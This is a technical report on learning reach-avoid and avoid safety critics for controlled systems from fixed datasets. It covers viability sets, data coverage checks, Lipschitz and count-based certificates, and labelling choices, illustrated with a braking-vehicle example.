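# Learning reach-avoid safety critics from fixed datasets

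## What a reach-avoid critic is and what changes when the data are fixed

A reach-avoid critic is a learned function that takes the current state of a controlled system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, and estimates whether the system can still reach a goal without failing on the way. If the task has no goal, it estimates only whether the system can still avoid failure. Engineers use such functions to check another controller's decisions. If the critic rates an action as safe, the action goes through; otherwise, a safer action replaces it. *Back to Base* (Begzadic, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind built on a reach-avoid value. The filter steers a robot clear of unsafe states and back to a chosen region, such as a charging station, while changing the robot's ordinary controller as little as possible.

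The definitions come from control theory and the learning methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choice of actions from the results of earlier ones. Usually the program gathers those results itself, by acting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as one that uses only data collected earlier. This is useful for safety work because nobody has to run a half-trained controller on a road, but the program can't test its estimates by trying actions.

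### States, actions and margins

A state s is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment. An action a is what the controller does next, and s′ is the state that follows. Each recorded transition contains a state, an action, the next state and a safety label. A fixed dataset is a collection of such transitions that the learner cannot add to during training. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the recordings, such as a human driver, an old controller, or a mixture of several.

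For example, a vehicle is d metres from a wall, where d is a whole number from 0 to 6, and moves towards it at speed v, which is 0, 1 or 2. Each action changes v by −1, 0 or +1 within those limits, and then d falls by the new v. The vehicle fails if d drops below 0. Its goal is to stand still at most 1 metre from the wall (v = 0 and d ≤ 1). There are 7 × 3 = 21 starting states, written (d, v).

The failure margin h(s) is above 0 when state s violates the safety constraint, and 0 or below otherwise. For the vehicle, we can use h = −d, which gives h = 0 when the vehicle touches the wall at d = 0, which is still allowed, and h = 1 when it is one metre past the wall. The target margin ℓ(s) is 0 or below when s lies in the goal region, and above 0 otherwise. For the vehicle, we can use ℓ = max{d − 1, v}.

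Margins for real problems take more work to define. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a car swerving around an obstacle on a slippery road, where a manoeuvre that misses the obstacle may still send the car into a spin. Their margin is a smooth maximum of two numbers. The first turns positive when the rectangles around the car and the obstacle overlap, and the second when the car leaves its stable handling range. This form of smooth maximum is always slightly larger than the true maximum, so a thin band of acceptable states near the limit counts as failure from the start.

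Sign conventions vary between papers. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) marks failure with values at or below 0, and *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives positive values to states from which the system can succeed. This report uses the opposite convention, so values above 0 mean failure in every formula below. Multiplying by −1 converts between the two.

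### The avoid value and the reach-avoid value

The margin h describes only the present moment. A fast vehicle just short of an obstacle has hit nothing yet, but its brakes cannot save it, and Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this case to separate states that are safe now from states that can stay safe. The avoid value V(s) captures the difference. It is the worst failure margin that the system meets from s onwards under the best available actions, and it satisfies

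V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }.

The rule takes the lowest value among the states that the available actions lead to, then returns the larger of that value and the current state's margin. A rule like this, which computes a state's value from its own margins and the value of the next state, is called a backup.

The sign of V(s) determines whether the system can avoid failure from state s. If V(s) is at or below 0, some course of action keeps the margin at or below 0 forever, so the system never fails. If V(s) is above 0, every course of action leads to a state whose margin is above 0, so the controller cannot prevent failure. A state is viable if some course of action from it avoids failure forever. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the traditional name for the set of viable states, the viability kernel.

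For the vehicle, the best course for avoiding the wall is always to brake. From speed 0 or 1 it can stop without losing any distance, because the speed changes before the position does. From speed 2 it must pass through speed 1 and loses one metre. The avoid values follow:

| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
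| v = 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| v = 2 | **1** | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |

Twenty of the 21 states are viable. The state (0, 2) is not, because the hardest braking only reduces the speed to 1 and the vehicle ends one metre past the wall. The margin at (0, 2) is 0, so a check of the current margin alone would classify the state as safe.

A critic can also assign a value, written Q(s, a), to a state and an action together. For the avoid problem, Q(s, a) = max{h(s), V(s′)}. At (2, 1), accelerating leads to (0, 2) and has the value 1, while holding speed leads to (1, 1) and has the value −1. The state is viable, but accelerating, one of its three actions, makes hitting the wall unavoidable a full step before contact.

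Avoiding failure is often easy for a system that does nothing. Parked at (6, 0), the vehicle is safe for ever and never arrives. The reach-avoid value adds the goal:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), min over a of V(s′) } }.

The inner minimum is low if the system is at the goal now or can get there later. The outer maximum replaces that low value with a high one if the system fails on the way. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) derive this recursion in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* and show that the value is at or below 0 exactly when the system can reach the target without first failing. When a state can lead back to itself, as (6, 0) can, the recursion has more than one solution, which is one reason practical learning rules add a discount factor.

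When the rules are fully known, the vehicle's reach-avoid value is 0 in the 20 viable states, because from any of them it can move up to the wall at speed 1 and stop. The value is 1 in (0, 2). The avoid and reach-avoid values agree in this example but need not in general. If the vehicle had no accelerator, (6, 0) would keep its avoid value of −6, but its reach-avoid value would rise to 5 because the vehicle could never get closer to the wall.

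The two sets can also differ in the other direction. Hsu and colleagues point out that a system that is bound to fail eventually may still be able to reach the target first, and Li and colleagues likewise don't count violations that occur after the system reaches the target. If the goal were "reach d = 0 at any speed", the state (0, 2) would count as a success even though the system would crash one step later. A designer who wants lasting safety therefore has to choose a goal in which the system can remain, such as standing still in front of a wall.

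### Why a limit on total cost is a different requirement

Most safe reinforcement learning methods instead assign a cost to each violation, and the learner maximises reward while keeping the expected sum of costs below a limit. The sum is usually discounted, so a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1.

An average over many runs can hide a crash. A policy that hits the wall in one run out of a hundred, at a cost of 1 each time, has an expected cost of at most 0.01, well within a limit of 0.1. Discounting further reduces the weight of late crashes. With γ = 0.99, a crash 200 steps away counts for about 0.13. Yu and colleagues object that a car must keep its distance from other traffic at every moment, not just on average. The limit is also hard to set. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) note in their survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, that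 it takes tuning or prior familiarity with the task.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, explain why the obvious fix of setting the limit to zero works badly with learned values. Total cost is never negative, so a safe state has a value of exactly 0, which a neural network with any approximation error will seldom output. The user then needs a tolerance, and choosing it raises the same problem as choosing the limit. The avoid value can be positive or negative, so a small error changes the classification only of states close to the boundary, though in the braking example these include (1, 2), which is viable with no margin.

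Cost limits are appropriate where harm accumulates, as with fuel use or wear. The worst-case form can also handle these cases. Yu and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and use its negative as the failure margin, so exceeding the budget counts as a failure.

Randomness raises a harder objection, because the recursions above assume that a state and an action determine the next state. In a random system, nearly every state may have some small probability of failure, and Ganai and colleagues consider the expected worst margin of little use for a strict constraint. They describe an alternative that replaces h with a yes-or-no violation signal and learns the probability of ever failing. This requires choosing an acceptable probability of failure, which is the kind of threshold that the worst-case value was meant to remove.

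### From grids to recorded data

Control engineers computed these values long before anyone learned them from data. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the user supplies equations for the system's motion, lays a grid over the state space and solves a partial differential equation backwards in time from the failure set, usually against the worst disturbance the model allows. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft. The failure set contains every configuration in which they are within five miles horizontally, and the computation finds all earlier configurations from which one pilot cannot guarantee avoiding the failure set against every possible action by the other.

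The method handles nonlinear motion and sets of any shape, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five. Faster hardware has raised this limit less than one might expect. Weekly and Bayen solve a standard three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, fast enough to recompute the solution inside a robot's control loop. In four dimensions, 51 points per axis make 6.8 million cells and take 0.22 seconds, too slow for their target of 30 solutions a second. Six dimensions at the same spacing would need about 17.6 billion cells. Engineers can split some larger systems into small parts and solve them separately, as Bansal and colleagues report for a ten-dimensional quadrotor, but whether a system can be split depends on the structure of its equations.

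Learning methods can avoid the need for both the grid and the equations. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, modified the avoid backup so that standard reinforcement learning converges on it. They checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions on problems small enough to have them, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Hsu and colleagues (2021) modified the reach-avoid backup in the same way. Yu and colleagues (2022) added task reward, with a policy that maximises reward inside the viable set and minimises the worst violation outside it. According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, Yu and colleagues' largest problem had a 112-dimensional state made up of lidar readings.

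Those dimension counts measure how large a problem a method can handle, not how accurate its solution is. Researchers can check a learned critic against a grid solution only when the problem is small enough to solve on a grid. For larger problems, Hsu and colleagues had to simulate many runs instead, which can reveal errors only along the simulated paths.

All these learners also acted while they learned, mostly in simulators. Li and colleagues borrowed a deliberately pessimistic technique from offline learning, but their algorithm still generates new trajectories from its current estimates. In 2024 the work began moving to fixed datasets, starting with FISOR, a method from Zheng and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues have since learned an avoid value from recordings of real vehicles in extreme driving, and Wang and Zhang learn the viable set from recorded transitions, without a model of the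 system.

### Two errors, and how a learner finds them

A critic can be wrong in two ways. It raises a false alarm when it rejects a safe state or action, for example by assigning a value of 1 to (1, 2), from which immediate braking still works. It gives an unsafe approval when it accepts a state or action from which the system cannot avoid failure, for example by assigning a value of 0 to (0, 2). False alarms reduce performance, and enough of them keep the vehicle from moving at all, but an unsafe approval can lead to the loss of the vehicle.

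Suppose that a critic has the correct value, 1, for braking at (0, 2). The dataset has no example of a vehicle holding its speed there, so the critic guesses 0 for that action, where the true value is 2. The backup takes the minimum over actions, so V(0, 2) becomes 0. This error can spread to actions that the dataset does cover. At (2, 2), holding speed leads to (0, 2), so that action also gets the value 0 and looks acceptable, even if the dataset contains this transition and records it correctly.

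An online learner that follows this critic holds its speed at (2, 2) and again at (0, 2), then hits the wall. The crash enters its data with a margin of 2, the next backup raises V(0, 2) to 1, and holding speed at (2, 2) becomes unacceptable. Acting on the mistaken approval caused a crash, but it also produced the data that corrected the mistake. An offline learner can repeat its backups indefinitely and the 0 will stay, because no recorded transition contradicts it. The critic is not tested until somebody uses it.

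False alarms are harder to correct, even online. A learner that wrongly rates (1, 2) as hopeless avoids it, so unless it explores deliberately, it never observes the braking that would correct the estimate. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes the same asymmetry for learners that seek reward: acting on an estimate corrects values that are too optimistic, while exploration corrects those that are too pessimistic, and an offline learner can do neither.

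Experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that a network learns much less well when it cannot act. They trained pairs of networks on Atari video games, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. One network learned by playing, while the other learned only from the same batches of data in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. On average, the two networks assigned the highest value to different actions in more than three quarters of the states. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some of its values, and the overestimation grew with training. Training the passive network on the active one's learning targets removed the overestimation but closed only a little of the performance gap. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main source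 of the problem is a flexible network extrapolating from data that cover some actions poorly, and that backups amplify it.

That study measured game scores and did not count unsafe approvals. The mechanism still applies to a reach-avoid critic, which is also a network trained by backups that select the most favourable action. Interaction does not fully solve the problem either, since *DisCor* (2020) documents cases in which corrective feedback is missing even for online learners that train from a store of past transitions.

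*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides newer, similar evidence from robotics. It compared online and offline agents on 31 tasks, with each agent learning a predictive model of its surroundings and training its policy inside that model. Offline agents drifted into states that their data hardly covered, predicted badly there, chose worse actions and drifted further. In a simple maze, the typical position on the online agent's path had 650 earlier visits in the data, compared with 54.5 for an offline agent trained on the same data. A modest amount of new experience repaired much of the damage, and in one set-up, additional interaction equal to 6% of the offline dataset restored the online agent's performance. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot collect even that much. Chen and colleagues also found that recordings of expert behaviour alone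 were not enough and that adding exploratory data helped, so much of what an offline critic can get right depends on the choices of whoever collected the data.

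## Checking which states the dataset can certify

A fixed dataset limits which states a critic can certify as safe, whatever the learning method. A state may be safe but impossible to certify because the dataset doesn't include the action that would keep the system safe there. Engineers should look for such states before training, when they may still be able to request more recordings or restrict where the system will operate.

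### What the recordings have to cover

The dataset must contain the states the critic will evaluate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls coverage the central challenge of offline learning because, in states the behaviour policy never visited, the data hold no information about what to do and no algorithm can reliably improve on that policy. This is a problem for safety work because careful drivers avoid the states near the boundary, where the critic's output matters most.

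A dataset that visits a state can certify it only if it also contains the saving action there, another in the state that follows, and so on until the vehicle is out of danger. For example, a vehicle at (1, 2) is one metre from the wall and moving at speed 2. Braking there leads to (0, 1), where the vehicle has to brake again, so certifying (1, 2) requires recordings of braking in both states. Even a thousand recordings of the vehicle holding its speed at (1, 2) don't show what happens when it brakes there.

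If an action can have several outcomes, the data must also show how often each occurs. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) shows that one recorded transition is enough to evaluate an action without error if the state and action determine the next state, but that exact evaluation may require infinitely many transitions if the next state is random.

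Finally, the dataset must include examples of failure unless the failure margin h is a formula, such as the distance to a wall, that the designer can compute for states nobody visited. If the safety labels come only from the recordings, and every recording is safe, a critic that labels every state safe fits the data perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore assume a dataset with both safe and unsafe trajectories.

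### The data-supported viable set

The data-supported viable set contains the states from which the system can avoid failure by taking, in each state it reaches, an action the dataset records there. More exactly, it is the largest set in which every state satisfies the safety constraint and has at least one recorded action whose recorded outcomes all stay in the set.

For a small system, a short program can find this set. It starts with every recorded state that satisfies the constraint, then deletes each state from which no recorded action leads to a state still on the list. Each deletion may leave another state without such an action, so the program repeats the pass until there are no more states to delete.

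Some papers define support by what the behaviour policy could have done. Zheng and colleagues restrict the minimum in their backup to actions that the behaviour policy takes with nonzero probability, and Wang and Zhang prove that their method recovers a supported set if safe continuations have at least some fixed probability under that policy. A finite dataset contains only a sample of those actions. If a driver brakes at (1, 2) on 1% of visits, there is about a 37% chance that 100 recorded visits will contain no braking.

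The supported set can certify a path that no single vehicle drove. Suppose the only vehicle that starts at (6, 2) holds its speed to (4, 2), brakes to (3, 1), accelerates to (1, 2), then holds its speed and hits the wall. Another vehicle drives at a steady speed of 1 through (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), then stops at (1, 0), inside the goal region. If we follow the first recording to (3, 1) and then switch to the second, we get a safe path from (6, 2) to the goal, which proves that the first vehicle could have avoided the crash.

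Fujimoto and colleagues prove a theorem for the corresponding problem with rewards. A policy is batch-constrained if it uses only recorded state–action pairs in the states it visits. A dataset is coherent if every next state is also the start of some recorded transition, unless the episode really ends there. In a deterministic system with a coherent dataset, their restricted form of Q-learning finds the best batch-constrained policy, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. Like the Q-learning backup, the avoid backup can join recordings because it depends only on the next state, not on which trajectory a transition came from.

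Two recordings can be joined only if they pass through the same state. In the example, both vehicles pass through exactly (3, 1). With continuous measurements, two vehicles almost never have identical positions and speeds, so the learner has to treat nearby states as equivalent. The state also has to include everything that affects the outcome. If the first vehicle carried a heavy load and the second was empty, but the dataset doesn't record the load, the joined path may be one that neither vehicle could drive.

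### The braking example with gaps

With complete data, all of the vehicle's 21 states except (0, 2) are viable. Removing only the recordings of braking at speed 2 when d is 3 or less leaves each of the four affected states with just one recorded next state, because accelerating at speed 2 has the same effect as holding.

The first pass removes (0, 2) and (1, 2) because holding speed takes the vehicle past the wall. The second removes (2, 2) because it leads only to (0, 2), and (3, 2) because it leads only to (1, 2). The third changes nothing, leaving 17 states in the supported set. If the critic rejects every state the data can't certify, the three viable states outside this set are false alarms.

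A neural network might fill the gap. The dataset contains successful braking from speed 2 at 4, 5 and 6 metres, so a network could learn that braking from speed 2 works. The table compares the results.

| State | Viable in fact | Data-supported | Critic that assumes braking always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | no | no | approved: **unsafe approval** |
| (1, 2) | yes | no: false alarm | approved |
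| (2, 2) | yes | no: false alarm | approved |
| (3, 2) | yes | no: false alarm | approved |
| (4, 2), (5, 2), (6, 2) | yes | yes | approved |

The network recovers all three lost states but also adds the one state from which the vehicle can't avoid the wall. Another network might, by luck, have extended the line 1 − d from the avoid values at 4, 5 and 6 metres (−3, −4 and −5) down to the wall and classified all seven states correctly. Both networks fit the braking recordings equally well, so an engineer can't use the dataset to determine which one to trust.

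A gap in the data can also affect the reach-avoid answer alone. Suppose that, in addition, every recording of a parked vehicle shows it staying parked. The supported set for the avoid problem still has 17 states, because a parked vehicle is safe where it is. To find the reach-avoid set, we start from the goal states (0, 0) and (1, 0) and keep adding states in which a recorded action leads safely into the set. This adds all seven states at speed 1, then (4, 2), (5, 2) and (6, 2), for a total of 12. The five states in which the vehicle is parked between 2 and 6 metres from the wall are never added, because no recording shows a parked vehicle setting off.

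### Safe stretches and crashes as evidence

Recordings make it much easier to prove that a state is safe than that it is unsafe. Under deterministic dynamics, if a recording continues from state s for 50 steps without a failure, failure is avoidable from s for at least 50 steps, because repeating the same actions would give the same result. Wang and Zhang therefore keep such states in their learned set for the corresponding horizon, even when the network would reject them.

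A recording proves safety only for its length. If a vehicle 6 metres from the wall holds a speed of 2, its first three steps are safe, but it hits the wall on the fourth. A recording proves safety forever only if it returns to a state it has already visited, since the system could then repeat the loop. The braking vehicle meets this condition once it has parked, because it then stays in the same state.

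A recorded crash proves only that one sequence of actions fails. Other actions might have avoided the crash, even if a hundred drivers crashed from the same state in the same way. The dataset can show that (0, 2) is hopeless only if it contains every distinct action there and each one leads to a failure or to another hopeless state. When steering angle or brake pressure varies continuously, no finite dataset can contain every action, so showing that a state is hopeless also requires an assumption about the actions between the recorded ones.

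In a deterministic system with exact measurements and correct margins, a critic that approves only states in the data-supported viable set never approves an unsafe state. It rejects both states from which no policy can succeed and states with too little data, and the dataset is often insufficient to tell them apart. Randomness also weakens the evidence of safety, because a recorded trajectory may have stayed safe by luck.

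### Proofs from dense coverage

Formal proofs for continuous systems replace exact matches with a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how much a function can change per unit of distance. The function's value at a recorded point therefore also limits its values nearby.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use this idea to prove that a learned safe set is correct. They learn a control barrier function, which assigns a number B(x) to each state x and limits how fast that number may rise, so that the system cannot leave the set where B is 0 or below. They assume that the equations of motion are known. Their training conditions, in this report's sign convention, are:

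- B(x) ≤ −γ₁ at the expert's recorded states, apart from those near the edge of the recorded region;
- B(x) ≥ γ₂ at artificial points in a thin layer around the recorded region;
- at each recorded state, the expert's own action keeps the rise of B below its limit, with γ₃ to spare.

The three γ are positive safety margins. If every point in the layer lies within distance ε of an artificial point, then B is at least γ₂ − Lε throughout the layer. This bound is positive when ε < γ₂/L, so the certified set can't extend beyond the recorded region. The same argument extends the other two conditions from the sampled points to the space between them. The method needs no recorded crashes because it treats everything just outside the data as forbidden.

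Robey and colleagues checked every condition on a two-dimensional example. They used γ₂ = 0.3 and a covering distance of about 0.033, so within the layer B could change by up to 9 per unit of distance. The condition on the expert's actions was much tighter. With γ₃ = 0.01 and a covering distance of about 0.017, the checked quantity could change by only 0.6 per unit.

The certified set was small. The safety constraint allowed every point with both coordinates at or below 1, but the expert had driven in circles around the origin, and the proof covered only a ring between radius 0.23 and radius 0.40. Even the ring's centre was uncertified. Robey and colleagues partly remedy this by also counting an enclosed region as safe if every route from it to a failure passes through the certified set. In simulation, vehicles that started well outside the ring moved into it and stayed, but the theorem doesn't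 guarantee this.

When collecting data, the expert should demonstrate how to move away from the unsafe set, because a strong movement away from it satisfies the third condition by a larger margin. Ordinary driving records may contain few such movements.

As with grid methods, the main obstacle to larger problems is the number of samples needed. Covering a region of width r to within a distance ε takes on the order of (r/ε)ᵈ samples in d dimensions. Demonstrations help because they concentrate on the part of the space that the task uses. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reduces the number of samples by choosing its levels of B more carefully, but its bound still grows exponentially with the dimension.

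Later work relaxes the need to know the system's equations. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) computes a safe set from one-step recordings of an unknown system if the user knows a valid Lipschitz constant for it. *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data* (2026) uses a condition of similar form. The Lipschitz constant times the sampling gap, in time and state together, must be smaller than the margin by which the requirement holds at the recorded points.

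The constant is hard to obtain from data alone. The steepest change in a dataset is only a lower bound on the steepest change in the system, and the dataset may not include the sudden jumps that a wall or a patch of ice can cause.

The sampling gap can also be misleading. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) certify a heating and cooling controller that has to keep eight simulated zones between 20 and 26°C. They multiply each estimated Lipschitz constant by a covering distance and add the results to get a safety buffer of 0.997°C. The buffer has to be smaller than 3°C, half the width of the band, and every recorded next temperature has to be at least 0.997°C inside the band.

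To measure coverage, they find the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour in the dataset and take the largest. Contrary to their claim, this doesn't guarantee that every state is within that distance of a record. In the vehicle example, the recordings of braking from speed 2 are at 4, 5 and 6 metres. Each has a neighbour 1 metre away, so the measure gives 1 metre, but the state at the wall is 4 metres from the nearest of these recordings. This error could affect the certificate, because the temperature part of the buffer is 34.6 times a covering distance of 0.0107°C. If the true distance were 0.1°C, that part alone would be about 3.5°C and the certificate would fail.

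The dataset also has to cover the states the finished controller will visit. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, point out that proofs of this type assume data spread over the whole region of operation, so that the system never reaches an unfamiliar state. A safety filter makes this harder to ensure because it changes the controller's actions and therefore the states that follow. Tabbara and Sibai drop the assumption and instead penalise unfamiliar states during training.

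### Proofs from counts

If a system has a finite number of states and its actions have random outcomes, an engineer can count transitions instead of measuring distances. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses these counts to build a shield, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state.

They estimate the probability of each transition and put an interval around the estimate. If the dataset contains an action N times in a given state, the interval extends by

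η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

on each side, where δ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true value. They then compute each action's chance of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state, using the worst probabilities that the intervals allow and the best actions afterwards. The shield permits an action if this worst-case chance is above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk that the user accepts.

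For example, suppose the brakes occasionally slip at speed 2, leaving the vehicle's speed unchanged. At (1, 2), a slip makes the vehicle hit the wall. The dataset contains 50 attempts to brake there and no slips. With δ = 0.05, η is √(3.69/100) ≈ 0.19, so the true chance of a slip could be as high as 19%. If θ is 0.2, the shield barely permits braking.

However, this interval covers only one transition. The vehicle has 63 state-action pairs, and if each can have two outcomes, there are 126 probabilities to estimate. To be 95% confident in all of them together, we divide 0.05 by 126, which increases η to about 0.29. The shield then blocks the vehicle from braking at (1, 2), even though all 50 recorded attempts succeeded.

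*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives a much tighter bound than the formula above when an event is rare. For 50 attempts without a slip and δ = 0.05, its upper limit is about 7%, compared with 19%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 368 attempts without a slip, compared with 18,445.

No number of clean attempts can prove that a slip is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest assuming a minimum probability for every possible transition. After 50 clean attempts, the lower limit for successful braking is about 93%, which leaves at most about 7% for an unseen outcome. This rules out an unseen outcome if the assumed minimum is 10%, but not if it is 5%. Galesloot and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the user already knows which transitions exist, which states are unsafe,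 and which are targets, though this is a lot to know in advance for a real vehicle.

Galesloot and colleagues prove that if those assumptions hold and every state has an action that meets the threshold, then with high probability every permitted action is also acceptable in the true system. They added the shield to existing offline methods and tested it on four simulated problems, with 1,000 repetitions each. It helped most when data were scarce. On a simplified Pac-Man game with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a slippery grid with holes, shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but, much like the parked vehicle, never reached the goal.

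The guarantee applies to each decision separately. The shield does not account for risks the policy has already taken, so a policy could repeat a permitted action with a small risk until failure becomes likely. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by requiring every choice to stay within a budget for the total probability of failure. In their experiments, shields built from estimated frequencies often broke the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes, while shields built from intervals met it. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. These experiments used a simulator to sample every action in every state, which gives much more even coverage than a fixed dataset usually does.

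### Checks to run before training

Most real datasets are too sparse for either type of proof, but the same ideas lead to quick checks. These checks test only the data, and *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) warns that a certificate for the composition of a training set doesn't bound the behaviour of the policy trained on it.

1. Set aside some whole trajectories for later testing before looking at anything else.
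2. List every next state that never appears as the start of a transition, and find out why. It may be a failure, a genuine end or a recording that ran out of time. Wang and Zhang keep time limits separate from failures. Counting a time limit as a failure creates false alarms, while counting it as lasting safety could approve a vehicle whose recording stopped at (0, 2).
3. Count the failures, then look at the states a few steps before them. If the drivers all took the same action there, the data can't show whether another action would have worked.
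4. Choose test points throughout the region where the system will operate, including states to which a safety filter might steer it, and measure the distance from each to the nearest record. Repeat this for the emergency actions alone, such as hard braking. Distances between records will not reveal a hole.
5. Find pairs of records with nearly the same state and action, and compare what happened next. If the results differ by more than the measurement error, the system may be random or the state may lack an important variable, and one safe recording is no longer a proof.
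6. Group similar states into cells and compute the supported set twice, once for avoiding failure and once for reaching the goal. Cells can join recordings that don't really meet, so repeat the calculation with smaller cells. States that drop out as the cells shrink depend on the assumption that neighbouring states behave alike.
7. Compare both sets with the states that the task requires. If a necessary state is missing, record the missing action under controlled conditions, supply a trusted model for it, or keep the system away from that state.

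## Choosing the safety labels and the learning rule

Before training, the designer has to convert each recording into numerical labels and choose the backup that combines them. Both choices shift the boundary between approved and refused states by an amount the designer can calculate.

### Turning a cost signal into a failure margin

The braking vehicle has a graded margin, h = −d, which changes steadily as the wall gets closer. Most public datasets give less information about safety. DSRL, the standard benchmark for offline safety methods, is a collection of recorded robot-control and driving tasks. It supplies only a cost, which is zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore set h = −1 when the cost is zero and h = M = 25 when it is positive. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani,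 Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a successor to FISOR, uses the same two values.

In a deterministic system with an exact, undiscounted critic, any positive M gives the same classification. In practice M matters because these critics train on squared error, which is minimised by the average of the possible outcomes. The same state and action can have different outcomes because the system is random, the state lacks a variable, or the network doesn't separate neighbouring states.

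Suppose an action leads to immediate failure with probability p and to lasting safety otherwise. The average target is

pM + (1 − p)(−1) = p(M + 1) − 1,

which is at or below 0 when p ≤ 1/(M + 1). With M = 25, the critic accepts a failure probability of up to 3.8%. With M = 1, it accepts up to 50%. A true worst-case value would be M for any p above zero.

For example, suppose the vehicle's brakes slip 10% of the time at (1, 2), and each slip sends it into the wall. Braking there has the value 1.6 with M = 25 and −0.8 with M = 1, so the critic with M = 1 classifies braking as safe despite the 10% chance of a crash. If the brakes slip 3% of the time, the value with M = 25 is −0.22, and both critics classify braking as safe.

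M therefore sets a risk limit, but Zheng and colleagues chose it to keep the average predicted value near 0, where they found their method worked best. A designer can check this average without running the policy. By the same arithmetic, the average value is 0 when the average risk in the data equals 1/(M + 1). Tuning M this way sets the limit at the average risk in the data, so data from reckless drivers would produce a more lenient critic. They used M = 1 for their imitation-learning experiments.

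Graded margins don't prevent the averaging. A 10% chance of ending one metre past the wall and a 90% chance of stopping two metres short of it average to −1.7, which looks comfortably safe. Graded margins do help a critic distinguish a near miss from a large clearance, so they are worth computing where the sensors allow it. In a small navigation example, Zheng and colleagues use the hazard radius minus the distance to the nearer of two hazards. Their formula is correct, but a sentence in their appendix reverses the sign.

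The label also has to go on the right state. Wang and Zhang assume that the cost of a transition depends only on the state in which it ends, which holds for the robot and driving tasks they use. If a driver at (1, 2) holds speed and hits the wall, the failure label belongs on the state past the wall. Putting it on (1, 2) creates a permanent false alarm there, because the backup takes the maximum with h(s) and no recording of successful braking can lower the value.

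### Time-outs and real endings

Standard reinforcement learning code multiplies the next state's value by zero when an episode ends. This is correct for rewards, since none are earned after the end. In an avoid backup, however, 0 is the highest acceptable value. If a crash ends the recording and the code replaces the crashed state's value with 0, the target for the last safe state is max{−1, 0} = 0 instead of the correct 25, and the critic classifies the action that caused the crash as acceptable.

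Each kind of ending therefore needs its own target:

- **Failure:** use the failure margin of the final state, even if the simulator reports the failure as an ending with no cost, as when a robot falls over.
- **Arrival at the goal:** use the larger of the final state's two margins, ℓ and h.
- **Time-out:** use the critic's current estimate for the final state.

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) handles time-outs this way. It describes the time limit as a limit on data collection only, because repeated backups carry information back from beyond the end of any single run. Wang and Zhang also look up the final state's value after a time-out, and do the same when an episode really ends without a violation.

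With a fixed dataset, this works only if the final state, or one very like it, also appears as the start of a recorded transition. Otherwise the critic has no training target there, and the value passed back to earlier states is whatever the network extrapolates.

### Why the backups use a discount

The usual learning rules blend the original backup with the margin at the current moment, using a discount factor γ slightly below 1. For the avoid problem, the rule is

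V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) },

and for the reach-avoid problem it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ ℓ(s), h(s) } + γ max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), min over a of V(s′) } }.

Zheng and colleagues use the first, with γ = 0.99, and take the minimum only over actions that the data support. Hsu and colleagues introduced the second.

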